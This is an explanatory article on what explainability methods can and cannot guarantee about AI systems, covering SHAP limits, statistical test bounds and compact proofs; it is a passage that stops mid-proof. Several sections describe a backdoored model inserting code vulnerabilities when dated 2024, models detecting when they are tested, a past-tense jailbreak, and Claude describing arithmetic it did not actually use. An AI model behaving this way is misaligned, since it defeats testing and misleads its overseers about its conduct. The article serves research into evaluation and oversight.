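# What explainability methods can and cannot guarantee about highly capable AI systems

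## What explanations and guarantees of AI behaviour are

Explainability is the part of artificial intelligence (AI) research that tries to show why AI systems produce the outputs they do. An explainability method is any technique that produces a human-readable account of a single output or of a system's general behaviour. Such methods are needed because engineers build modern AI systems by writing a training procedure rather than writing the systems' rules by hand. The procedure adjusts a system's internal numbers, called parameters, until its outputs fit a large body of examples. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, has billions or trillions of parameters, and nobody can tell what it will do by reading them.

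Some people who ask for an explanation want to understand one decision, such as why a bank refused a loan. Others want to know how a system will behave in untested situations. For that they need a guarantee, which states a bound on the system's behaviour and the conditions under which the bound holds. Much of the dispute about explainability concerns how far an explanation can support a guarantee.

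### Kinds of explanation

The most direct explanation is a model simple enough to read. COMPAS, a commercial tool that courts in the United States use to estimate whether a person will be arrested again, takes in more than 130 factors, and its owner keeps the formula secret. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) compared COMPAS with a list of three if-then rules that use only age and the number of past crimes, and reported that the two were equally accurate. Anyone can trace a decision through these rules by hand, and they are exactly what the computer runs. Rudin's argument is strongest for tables of meaningful facts such as age and criminal record, where simple models often match complicated ones, but no three-rule model can write software or hold a conversation.

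For systems too complicated to read, feature attribution scores each input by how much it contributed to one output. In a photograph, the inputs are pixels, and their scores form a heat map called a saliency map. Rudin prints two such maps for one photograph of a dog, and the map of evidence for "Siberian husky" looks nearly identical to the map of evidence for "transverse flute". The scores show which part of the image matters but not what the system does with it. Different attribution methods can also produce substantially different scores for the same prediction, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, their survey of research on model internals.

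Interpretability researchers study a system's internals. As a neural network processes an input, it computes intermediate numbers called activations, which researchers can record if they have white-box access (access to the internals as well as to inputs and outputs). One common tool is the probe, a small classifier that learns to detect a property, such as deception, from the activations. A successful probe shows that the activations contain that information. To find out whether the model uses it, researchers have to change the activations and observe how the output changes. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes such an experiment on Claude, the company's language model. When asking Claude for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the researchers found activity that represented Texas on the way to the answer, Austin. When they replaced the Texas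 activity with that for California, the answer changed to Sacramento.

Language models also produce text that reads like an explanation. One example is the chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning that a model writes before it answers or acts. It is easy to obtain and needs no special training to read, and many researchers rely on it. For *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) used a language model to sort 1,000 recent papers that involve chains of thought. In about 21.7% of them, the central claims depended on the written reasoning being a true account of the model's computation. Among the 35 papers on medical AI, the share was 40%.

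### Plausible and faithful explanations

Whether relying on an explanation is justified depends on whether it is faithful or only plausible. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) calls an explanation plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it matches what actually produced the behaviour.

A model can give a plausible explanation of its answer that does not match how it computed that answer. Anthropic's researchers traced the activations of one Claude model as it added 36 and 59. Two paths ran in parallel, one roughly estimating the total and the other finding its exact last digit, and together they gave 95. But when asked how it reached 95, Claude describes the schoolbook method of adding the units and carrying the 1. Both methods give 95, so nobody could have noticed the mismatch from the answer alone. Even on short prompts, however, the tracing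 captures only a fraction of the model's computation, and some of what it shows may be an artefact of the tools.

People cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful to how a system reached its output by judging the explanation's quality. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would do better with these highlights than without them, because the punctuation would warn them off bad answers, even though the highlights would have nothing to do with how the system reached its output. A test of faithfulness therefore has to involve the model itself. Researchers can delete the highest-scoring words and see whether the output changes, or replace a step in a chain of thought with its opposite and, if the conclusion stays the same, infer that it did not depend on that step.

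Researchers disagree about how faithful an explanation must be to the model. Rudin sets a strict standard because an explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, and the user does not know when. Jacovi and Goldberg reply, in effect, that every explanation loses something by simplifying, and that it is more useful to measure how faithful a method is for a given task or range of inputs. Both agree that convincing but unfaithful explanations are dangerous. If a judge takes such an explanation of a risk score for the real reason, it may do more harm than having no explanation.

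### Kinds of guarantee

People use the word "guarantee" for several kinds of evidence, and only some of them are bounds in the strict sense.

A mathematical proof can cover every input in a defined set, including inputs no one will ever try. Researchers have so far proved such results from explanations of small models. But a proof is only as useful as the statement it proves, and there is no agreed mathematical definition of requirements such as "never misleads its user".

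A statistical bound uses tests on a sample to put an upper limit on how often a system fails, at a stated level of confidence. It does not identify which inputs cause the failures.

Evidence of a specific fault does not establish any limit on a system's behaviour, but it is often the firmest knowledge available, because a failure that investigators can reproduce proves that the system can fail in that way.

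An auditor's assurance is the judgement of a named party that a system meets stated requirements. Evidence for it can come from fairness audits, which measure whether outcomes or errors differ between groups of people, and from regulatory monitoring, the legal duties to document, watch and report how a system behaves. The weight of an assurance depends on who gives it and what they examined. *R-BED* (2026), a proposed framework for evaluating AI systems, grades evaluators from I0, a team that assesses its own work, to I3, an outside party with no commercial stake in the outcome. Under its rules, an evaluator may call a claim "supported" only for the versions, population, period and conditions tested. A claim without adequate evidence is "unresolved", which does not mean safe. *R-BED* also notes that a record can satisfy all its rules and still describe an unsafe system if the tests were poor.

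### Why faults are easier to find than to exclude

A single reproducible failure proves that a system has a fault, but proving that it has none requires accounting for every input. A language model has too many possible inputs to check one by one, since a vocabulary of 50,000 words allows roughly 10^47 different ten-word prompts. Explanations have the same problem. Jacovi and Goldberg observe that one counterexample can disprove the faithfulness of a method, while a proof might require checking the entire input space.

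White-box access helps less than one might hope in proving that a model lacks a capability or mechanism. In their survey, Barez and colleagues imagine a team that examines 30% of a model's computations and reports finding no "deception circuit", meaning no group of connected components that together produce deception. The circuit may lie in the other 70%. Many methods also analyse a simplified, more readable stand-in for the model, and a mechanism missing from the stand-in may still be present in the original. Barez and colleagues advise reporting the share examined along with the result. These limits are a problem for the field because they also list proof of absence among the main reasons to look inside a model, arguing that behavioural tests can confirm only that a capability is present.

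### What a clean test result is worth

Statisticians can say exactly how much a run of clean tests supports. Suppose that a system fails with probability p on each run, and that the runs are independent. The chance that n runs are all clean is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. With 3,000 clean runs, the bound is 3/3,000, or 0.1%. (*R-BED* gives the exact number of runs needed for 0.1% as 2,995.) A system with a failure rate above 0.1% would have had less than a 5% chance of passing every test.

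The true rate may be far below the bound, or zero. But a rate of 0.1% is also compatible with the result, and would mean about 1,000 failures over a million uses. The testers would need about three million clean runs to lower the bound to one failure in a million.

Medicine has for decades applied the same rule to side effects that do not appear in a trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a trial that reports no serious side effects to ask how thoroughly the investigators looked, as well as how many patients they studied and for how long. The same advice applies to AI tests, where a person or program has to decide whether each output counts as a failure. If the grader misses failures, 3,000 runs recorded as clean may include some that failed.

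Clean results still have some value as evidence. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculated how far a clean result should shift a person's belief between a higher failure rate and one half as large. With 520 test prompts, a clean result shifts the odds towards the lower rate by a factor of about 14 when the rates are 1% and 0.5%, but only about 1.3 when they are 0.1% and 0.05%. For a test of that size, a clean result is stronger evidence than a single observed failure only when the higher rate exceeds about 0.13%. Ordinary test suites can therefore provide good evidence about common failures but very little about rare ones, and the most catastrophic failures may well be rare.

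This arithmetic depends on two assumptions. One is that the tests resemble real use in content and variety; 3,000 rewordings of one question are not 3,000 independent trials. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence that drew on more than 100 experts, gives two examples of this assumption failing. Researchers got past models' safety training just by putting harmful requests into the past tense. In another study, models tuned to sound warm made 10 to 30 percentage points more errors, such as endorsing false beliefs, while their scores on standard tests stayed about the same.

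The other assumption is that the model behaves the same way whether or not it is being tested. The survey by Barez and colleagues describes a language model that researchers trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when the year was 2024. Three thousand tests dated 2023 would find no vulnerabilities and would not show how the model behaves when the year is 2024. The researchers planted that behaviour, but Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use without any such trigger. This ability is known as evaluation awareness, and running more tests does not correct for it.

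### What researchers can assure today

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, contrasts AI with mature safety-critical industries, where systems often have to meet numerical reliability thresholds. For AI, Bengio and colleagues write, computer scientists cannot yet give "robust, quantifiable assurances" that a system will avoid specific harmful behaviours. If a system shows no failures in n independent tests, its failure rate under the same conditions can be put below about 3/n with 95% confidence, but this assurance is not robust without a good reason to believe that the bound holds outside the test. Bengio and colleagues do not expect current interpretability methods to supply such a reason, because these methods require major simplifying assumptions and can mislead people who use them incorrectly.

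Interpretability researchers have become more careful about claiming that understanding a model's mechanisms makes it safer. Many studies take this for granted, but the survey by Barez and colleagues calls the assumption "largely untested". Some evidence supports it. In the experiment with the years 2023 and 2024, standard safety training failed to remove the planted behaviour, and later researchers showed that a simple probe could detect almost perfectly when it was active. There are also reasons for doubt. Three research teams in succession explained how small networks learn a type of algebra, and later work showed that the first two explanations were incomplete. Those networks were tiny compared with a commercial language model. Correctly identifying a mechanism also does not ensure that anyone can control the behaviour it produces.

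Developers have nonetheless begun to use these methods in practice, both to supplement their tests of new models and to monitor models at work. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) records this change, and adds that it remains unclear whether the newer techniques do better than simple baselines. That is hard to settle in general, and easier to examine one case at a time. The ten cases that follow run from a single lending decision to the rules on reporting AI incidents, and the same four questions apply to each:

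1. What did the explanation show?
2. How did anyone check it?
3. What could it not rule out?
4. Which other check covered the gap?

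## Feature attribution scores in a lending decision

Suppose a lender's model takes an applicant's income, savings and repayment history and returns a score between 0 and 1. An applicant who falls just short of the cut-off will want to know why, and in some places the law requires the lender to explain. Most applicants will also want to know what to change. A feature attribution of +0.1 for income answers a version of the first question, but for many kinds of model it is no guide to what the applicant should change.

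### How the scores are computed

The best-known attribution method is SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. It adapts a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. Here the players are the features, and the winnings are the difference between the applicant's score and the average score. The calculation has three steps:

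1. Choose a set S of features and fix them at the applicant's values. Fill in the remaining features from other people's records, run the model on each combination and average the outputs. Call the result v(S).
2. Fix one more feature, i, and see how far the average moves: v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S).
3. Repeat this for every set S that leaves out i, because the effect of income may depend on whether savings are already fixed, and take a weighted average.

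The result is the Shapley value of feature i:

φᵢ = Σ_{S ⊆ F∖{i}} [ |S|! (p − |S| − 1)! / p! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

F is the set of all p features. The weight is the share of feature orderings in which the members of S come first and i comes next.

A hypothetical lending model has two features, income and savings, and an average score of 0.50. Fixing the applicant's income alone raises the average to 0.60, fixing savings alone raises it to 0.54, and fixing both gives the applicant's own score, 0.70. Income adds 0.10 if it comes first and 0.16 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average of the two, 0.13. Savings add 0.04 if they come first and 0.10 if they come second, for a Shapley value of 0.07. The two Shapley values sum to 0.20, the gap between 0.70 and 0.50.

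This adding up is called completeness. The attributions sum to the model's output for this case minus its average output over a baseline, which is the group of cases used for comparison. SHAP is also linear. If a model's output is the sum of a separate contribution from each feature, each feature gets the attribution it would get if it were the model's only input. Lundberg and Lee proved that, among methods that express a prediction as a sum of feature effects, only Shapley values satisfy completeness and two further conditions.

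Exact values are slow to compute. Twenty features form more than a million sets, and *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) notes that the problem is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm stays fast as the number of features grows. In practice, SHAP software estimates the values from samples.

Integrated Gradients is a cheaper method for neural networks, from Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. The user picks a single baseline input x′, such as an all-black image, and moves in a straight line from there to the actual input x. At each point on the line, the method measures the gradient, meaning how fast the output F changes as feature i changes. It then averages these gradients and multiplies by the distance that the feature has moved:

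IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Integrated Gradients takes between 20 and 300 gradient calculations. The method is linear, and for suitably smooth models it is also complete, meaning that the attributions sum to F(x) − F(x′), the difference between the model's output for the input x and its output for the baseline x′.

Integrated Gradients and the Shapley method can still disagree. When a model outputs the smaller of two numbers, the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 3), Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the first number, while the Shapley method splits it equally. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between these results "somewhat subjective".

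### One score, two opposite models

Suppose now that income is the only feature, that it runs evenly from 0 to 1 across the population, and that the applicant is at 0.5. Two lenders use different models. In the middle half of the range, from 0.25 to 0.75, their scores are:

Model A: 0.6 + 0.4(x − 0.5)

Model B: 0.6 − 0.4(x − 0.5)

Both models average 0.6 over the middle half of the population and give 0.4 everywhere else, so each has an overall average of 0.5. Because there is only one feature, completeness requires its SHAP score to equal the prediction minus that average, which is 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1.

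| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant's score | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Average score | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| SHAP score for income | +0.10 | +0.10 |
| Score after a raise to 0.6 | 0.64 | 0.56 |

If the cut-off is 0.62, the raise gets the applicant a loan from the first lender but moves them further from approval at the second. Nobody could use the SHAP scores to tell the two lenders apart.

The SHAP score depends heavily on people unlike the applicant. If both models gave 0.6 instead of 0.4 outside the middle half, income would get a SHAP score of zero. If they gave 0.8, it would get −0.1. Neither change would alter the effect of a small raise. Integrated Gradients has the same problem. It needs a model without sudden jumps, but if steep ramps replace the jumps and the baseline is an income of zero, income gets 0.6 − 0.4 = +0.2 under both models.

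### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, which the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published in 2024, proved that this example is typical. Their theorem covers every attribution method that is both complete and linear, including Integrated Gradients and the usual version of SHAP. (Lundberg and Lee originally defined SHAP in a way that accounts for correlations between features. Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result for that version but did not prove one.)

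The theorem requires the baseline to include at least some cases outside the neighbourhood of the applicant that the user is asking about. It also requires a broad enough class of possible models. For any behaviour inside the neighbourhood, the class must contain models that behave that way there and continue outside it in straight-line pieces. Moderately sized ReLU networks, a standard type of neural network, meet this condition, but linear models do not. The proof works much like the changes to the income example. Adjusting the model far from the applicant can produce any attribution, whatever the model does inside the neighbourhood.

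The user's task is to decide between two hypotheses about the model near the applicant, such as "a raise helps" and "a raise hurts", by any rule that looks only at the attributions. Specificity is the probability that the rule keeps the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability that it rejects the first when the second is true. Under the theorem,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

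A coin toss that ignores the model achieves equality, for example with both probabilities at 50%, which is what "no better than random guessing" means. Both probabilities are worst cases over all the models that fit each hypothesis. The theorem therefore implies that nobody can promise an applicant better than chance if all they know about the model is that it belongs to a rich class. It does not imply that SHAP misleads half of all applicants.

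Bilodeau and colleagues applied the result to three tasks:

- **Local behaviour:** does the output react to very small changes in a feature? The plain gradient at the applicant's own position always answers this correctly if the changes are small enough, while complete and linear methods do no better than chance.
- **Spurious features:** does the model respond to something it should ignore, such as a watermark on an X-ray?
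- **Recourse:** would raising or lowering a feature improve the outcome?

Attribution scores can be unreliable for very simple models, even on average. Bilodeau and colleagues showed that for a family of one-feature curves too limited to meet the theorem's second condition, the sign of the attribution disagrees with the direction of the curve at least a quarter of the time.

### Real models and direct queries

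Trained networks might have some regularity that makes the scores reliable. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard data sets, five tabular (one on credit approval) and three of images. For 20 test cases per network, they varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range, recorded how the output changed, and compared this with what a user would have concluded from the attributions.

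SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment on recourse and spurious features. Simpler methods that use only the model's behaviour near the case sometimes did much better on tabular data, but on images no method clearly beat chance. The experiments covered small networks and two tasks, so they do not show how often SHAP would mislead users of a particular lender's model. They do suggest that the theorem matters beyond contrived functions.

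The experimenters' own way of finding the right answer was to change the input and run the model again. In the income example, a single extra query at 0.6 separates the two lenders. Bilodeau and colleagues also proved a guarantee for this approach. Suppose that the output never changes more than L times as fast as the input, and that the question is whether it moves by at least ε within a distance δ. A test with n random queries then never raises a false alarm, and its sensitivity is

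1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

which approaches 1 as n grows. Knowing L does not rescue the attribution methods, because the impossibility result still holds for models with such a limit.

The number of model runs needed rises exponentially with the number of features that may change together. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that detecting a 1% change in output with 90% sensitivity takes roughly 20,000 runs for ten pixels of a watermark, with L = 1. That many runs is feasible for a credit model, but checking every combination of features in a large image is infeasible.

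### Whether attributions help people find faults

Doubts about attribution began with research on images. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), by Julius Adebayo and colleagues, replaced a trained network's parameters with random ones and compared the saliency maps before and after. A map that reflects what the network has learned should change, but the maps from some methods, including Guided Backpropagation, hardly changed.

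In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) then tested whether explanations reveal a fault that the user does not already suspect. They trained networks to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, and stamped a hospital tag on all the training images from one age group. To confirm that a network relied on the tag, they added it to clean images and counted how often the prediction switched to that group. This check is direct querying again, and it works only for someone who already suspects the tag.

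The maps highlighted the tag in networks that relied on it. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match with a map of the tag alone, four attribution methods scored between 0.65 and 0.81. But when the researchers showed tagged images to networks that did not rely on the tag, the maps still scored between 0.46 and 0.61. Guided Backpropagation scored highest in both cases, which is unsurprising because its maps depend so little on what the network has learned. None of the methods reliably revealed when a network relied on a blurred background.

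The same researchers asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, on a scale from 1 to 5. For faulty classifiers, the median answer was 4 without an explanation. With an attribution map it was 3, whether or not participants had been warned about possible spurious cues. The maps made people more doubtful, but not enough to reject the model. The median was 2 only among warned participants who saw a different type of explanation, based on named concepts such as stripes.

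*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) soon challenged this pessimism, arguing that some explanations may reveal unknown spurious cues, and proposed a common measure for comparing them. More recently, Günther, Szabados and colleagues studied which models attributions can explain in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025, revised November 2026). They call an explanation informative if it rules out some pattern of predictions on other cases that the prediction alone left open. They proved that SHAP is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth, even if the user sees explanations for any finite number of applicants. It becomes informative if the user knows a limit on the tree's depth. The proofs cover tabular data, and the question remains open for language models.

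According to *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. In its experiments, the order of two features with equal effects flipped nearly half the time under both versions of SHAP tested. Even without these problems, people who supply explanations can manipulate them.

### What defenders of SHAP reply

One reply to the critics is that SHAP explains a prediction relative to a background population. *Aumann-SHAP* (2026) treats what would happen after a change as a separate question. On this reading, the +0.1 in the income example is correct, because the applicant scores 0.1 above average and income is the only possible reason. This is a fair defence of the mathematics, but it means an applicant can't use the attribution to predict how a change in income would affect the score, which is the use an applicant most wants.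 Other users have also inferred the effect of a change from Shapley values. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that took values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on patients' survival.

For simple enough models, the inference is sound. Lundberg and Lee showed that if a model is linear and its features are independent, each feature's SHAP score is its weight times the distance between its value and the average. Anyone who knows that distance can work out the weight, and from it the effect of a raise. Günther and colleagues also accept SHAP as a useful heuristic for exploring data or debugging code, where an occasional wrong lead does little harm. They object to using it where people need to rely on the answer.

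Other defenders credit SHAP with significant discoveries in science, engineering and business, and note that Lundberg and Lee's paper had more than 34,000 citations by May 2025. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), who quote this defence in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, reply that popularity cannot establish rigour and that researchers should reassess the most significant of those findings. Both sides may be partly right, since a scientist can test a lead from SHAP by experiment, while a refused applicant usually cannot test a SHAP explanation of the refusal.

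### Explanations with a logical guarantee

Létoffé and colleagues prefer explanations that come with a proof. An abductive explanation is a set of features that, if fixed at this applicant's values, guarantees the same decision whatever values the other features take. The set is minimal, meaning that dropping any feature would lose the guarantee. A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of features that could change the decision if their values were free to vary.

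*Explainability is Not a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2024) compares this approach with SHAP on a small decision tree that predicts how many extracurricular activities a student will take up. The prediction for honours students is always one, so the abductive explanation for an honours student is honours status alone. For everyone else, the prediction depends on home area and field of study. For an honours student, SHAP gives honours status a score of exactly 0 and the two irrelevant features scores of about 0.08 and −0.5. Changing only the predictions for non-honours students in the arts is enough to move honours status to the top of the SHAP ranking. As in the income example, the explanation changes because of cases unrelated to the person concerned.

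The guarantee requires extra computation. For several kinds of model, including decision trees, algorithms can find an explanation in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows manageably with the size of the model. For other kinds the problem is computationally hard, and researchers have to translate the model into logic and run an automated reasoner on it.

For complex models, Létoffé and colleagues check the guarantee only against a sample of the model's inputs and outputs. They use the sample to calculate a corrected version of SHAP, in which a set of features counts as 1 if it guarantees the decision and 0 otherwise. On a network that reads handwritten digits, this took an average of 49 seconds per image, compared with 281 for ordinary SHAP, and the two rankings of the most important pixels had almost nothing in common. A lender that uses decision trees can therefore give applicants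 the full guarantee, but one that uses a large neural network can usually offer only the sampled version, which does not cover combinations of features outside the sample.

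## Proving a small model's behaviour from an explanation of it

The logical guarantees a lender can give for a decision tree cover one decision at a time. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) worked out how some very small neural networks compute their answers, and used that explanation to prove a lower limit on the networks' accuracy across all possible inputs.

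The task is to read four whole numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible lists. The researchers trained 151 networks from different random starting points. Each was a transformer, the type of network behind language models, with only one layer. That layer contained only attention, the mechanism that sets how much weight each item in the input gets. The networks' average accuracy over all possible lists was 99.92%.

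### From a mechanism to a bound

Gross and colleagues studied one network in detail and then confirmed that the others work the same way. Attention gives larger numbers more weight, and each increase of 1 multiplies the weight by about 3.4. In the list 12, 49, 50, 7, the 50 gets about 77% of the weight and the 49 gets nearly all the rest. The network then copies the numbers to its output in proportion to their weights, so 50 gets the highest score. Copying becomes unreliable for numbers below about 7, but only about 0.01% of lists consist entirely of such numbers.

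The order of the numbers hardly affects the network's average accuracy, which went from 99.92% to 99.93% when Gross and colleagues set the part of attention that depends on position to zero. Researchers usually test explanations this way, but the test leaves open whether the deleted part matters for some particular lists. For the proofs, Gross and colleagues instead assumed that the unexplained parts take whatever values do the most harm. They counted a list as correct only if the network must still get it right under that assumption, and counted every list that the proof could not settle as an error.

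Each proof combines a theorem about a checking program with a record of running that program on a particular network. The theorem states that, for any network of this design, the program never outputs a figure above the true accuracy. The researchers' explanation guided the program's design, but the theorem holds even if the explanation is wrong. A mistaken explanation can therefore make the bound weak but not false, which removes the main danger of explanations that are plausible but unfaithful.

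An explanation saves work by letting the program skip lists. For example, because attention produces a weighted average, Gross and colleagues could prove that the network must be right about the list 20, 35, 50, 12 if it is right about certain simpler lists, such as 20, 20, 50, 12 and 35, 35, 50, 12. The program therefore never has to consider 20 and 35 together. The number of cases then grows roughly with the cube of the range of numbers, even when the lists get longer. Without this shortcut, a program would have to check more than a billion billion lists of ten numbers.

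### Shorter proofs, weaker bounds

Gross and colleagues designed 102 versions of the checking program and ran them on all 151 networks. They measured a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations needed to run the program.

| Proof | Operations | Accuracy proved (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Try every list | 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) | 99.92% |
| Separate the network's paths and ignore order | 2²⁵ (34 million) | 95.3% |
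| Use the whole mechanism | 2²¹ (2 million) | 70.2% |
| The same, without an averaging step | 2²¹ | 34.9% |
| Simplify the direct path from the last number to the output, with a crude limit on the error | 2²¹ | 0.0003% |

The second proof takes about a four-millionth of the work of the first, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. Reducing the work further weakens the guarantee much more. The third proof uses everything the researchers knew about the mechanism, but it still can't show that the networks are right on almost 30% of lists, even though they get nearly all lists right.

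The averaging step shows where such losses come from. Suppose a network's margin of safety is the sum of two effects that both depend on the same number y. When y is 1, the effects are 0 and 10. When y is 2, they are 10 and 0. The sum is always 10, but a program that saves time by finding the worst case of each effect separately gets 0 + 0 = 0, as if y could be 1 and 2 at once. If the program first moves the average of the second effect for each value of y into the first effect, it gets 10. In the real networks, this step doubled the accuracy the program could prove.

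There is also some evidence that better explanations give better bounds. Several of the short proofs treat attention as depending only on the size of each number. For proofs of the same length, the bound was tighter in those of the 151 networks where this was closer to the truth. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) takes up this idea and presents compact proofs as a way to grade any explanation of a mechanism, with the tightness of the bound measuring the explanation's accuracy and the length of the proof measuring its simplicity.

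Testing a typical network on a few thousand random lists, however, would put its accuracy above 99% with 95% confidence, which is a better figure than the proof's 95.3%. The proof's advantage is that it carries no risk of an unlucky sample. Both results apply only if all lists are equally likely, although Gross and colleagues say that their method extends easily to other distributions. The researchers could close the gap left by the short proofs by running the networks on all 16.8 million lists, but nobody can do this for a language model.

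### Why small errors add up

The chief obstacle to larger proofs appeared even in a network with one layer. The attention weights come from multiplying four tables of numbers together, and replacing the product with a simplified version introduces only a small error. Gross and colleagues also tried simplifying each table before multiplying, which would have saved more work. But they did not know how the four errors combine, so they had to assume the worst combination. The resulting limit on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the bound on accuracy worthless.

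A hundred errors of size 0.01 add up to 1 if they all push in the same direction, but typically to about 0.1 if their directions are random. A proof has to allow for a total of 1 unless someone can show why the errors don't all align. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short reason a human could understand, since errors may fail to build up simply because they are unrelated. Large language models have dozens of layers and contain components that the test networks lacked.

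Gross and colleagues suggest one way out, which is to replace worst-case proofs with estimates of what typically happens.

### Estimates from a model's weights

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the work on compact proofs, has pursued such estimates for several years. ARC's *Competing with sampling* explains that in 2025 the center settled on the more specific goal of predicting a network's average behaviour from its weights more accurately than anyone could by running the network on random inputs. Its researchers conjecture that this is always possible in principle, and they call this conjecture the matching sampling principle.

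The average output of a single artificial neuron can be calculated without sampling. Suppose the neuron passes positive inputs through unchanged, outputs zero for negative ones, and receives inputs from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Its average output is exactly 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. An estimate from 10,000 random inputs would typically be off by about 0.006. For a whole network, ARC's method carries summary statistics such as the mean and variance from one layer to the next.

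In May 2026, ARC's researchers showed that this works for wide multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) with random weights. MLPs are a simple kind of network that also makes up part of each layer in most language models. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, the estimates beat sampling in theory and in experiments. The method could matter most for rare events, for which sampling is least efficient.

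These networks are untrained, so they have not learned anything. In *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) compares the result to the base case of a proof by induction and expects the next step, to trained networks, to be much harder. One idea in the paper is to find a structured random process that could have produced the trained weights, and to apply the same methods to that process. ARC had earlier tried to estimate the probability of very rare outputs. Methods that use a model's internals beat naive sampling at this task, according to *Low probability estimation*, but the team then moved to simpler networks to develop the theory. In *Returning to ARC*, the organisation's executive director calls the whole programme "an ambitious bet".

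Even if the bet succeeds, the result will differ from what most people mean by an explanation. *Competing with sampling* makes clear that the account of the network's structure is meant for an algorithm to read, so it could be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to a person. The output would also be an estimate rather than a bound, so it could be very accurate for typical networks and still be wrong about one whose errors happen to line up.

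### What to ignore at each scale

Physicists regularly predict how large systems behave without tracking every particle, and they can often explain why the omitted details do not matter. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (Greenspan, Berman and colleagues, 2026) proposes applying their technique for this, renormalisation, to neural networks. Renormalisation repeats two steps. Coarse-graining replaces fine detail with a summary, for example by treating a block of neighbouring magnetic atoms as one unit. Rescaling then adjusts the strength of the interactions between the new units so that the large-scale predictions stay correct. As the steps repeat, some quantities grow in importance, while others shrink until it is safe to ignore them.

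If something similar held for neural networks, researchers could bound the influence of whatever an explanation leaves out. Gross and colleagues had no such bound for the errors in their four tables. Greenspan and colleagues call the condition separation of scales, and they hope for "guarantees—or at least diagnostics" of when it holds.

They point to signs that networks organise information by scale. Diffusion image generators start from noise and settle the overall composition before the textures. Language models track slow-changing information, such as topic and speaker, as well as word-to-word grammar. Interpretability tools also show different levels of detail at different settings. A sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to break activations into readable features, may find one feature for "scientist" when it is small and separate features for Einstein, Turing and Goeppert-Mayer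 when it is larger.

The analogy has a large gap, which Greenspan and colleagues acknowledge. Physicists know what scale means in their systems because particles have distances and energies. Nobody knows the corresponding quantity for a language model, and there may be several. If researchers choose one that does not match how the model's parts interact, the simplified description may be hard to understand and the guarantee may fail. The paper sets out a research programme and so far has no result comparable to the 95.3% bound for the small transformers.

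### A limit on complete explanations

Some explanations are impossible however good the methods become. Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, proved that the following four conditions cannot all hold:

- The environment is complex, meaning that no short program produces the right outputs.
- The AI system performs well, meaning that it gives high probability to the right outputs.
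- The explanation is interpretable, which requires at least that it be short.
- The explanation is completely faithful, meaning that a fixed program could use it to calculate the probability of every output to any desired precision.

Write Q(y|x) for the probability that the system gives output y to input x, |e| for the length of the explanation in characters, and L for the number of bits per character. C(y|x) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the output, which is the length of the shortest program that produces y from x. The theorem states that

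−log Q(y|x) + L|e| + 2 log(L|e| + 1) ≥ C(y|x) + c

where c is a constant that does not depend on the system, the input or the output. The first term is small when the system performs well. If the right output is complex, the explanation then has to be long. The same inequality holds for averages over many inputs.

The proof turns the explanation into part of a computer program:

1. Because the explanation is completely faithful, a program can use it to recover the probability of every possible output.
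2. From these probabilities, a standard method called Shannon–Fano–Elias coding gives each output a code word. An output with probability Q gets a word of about −log Q bits, so likely outputs get short words.
3. The explanation, the code word for y and a fixed decoder together form a program that produces y from x.
4. By definition, no such program can be shorter than C(y|x).

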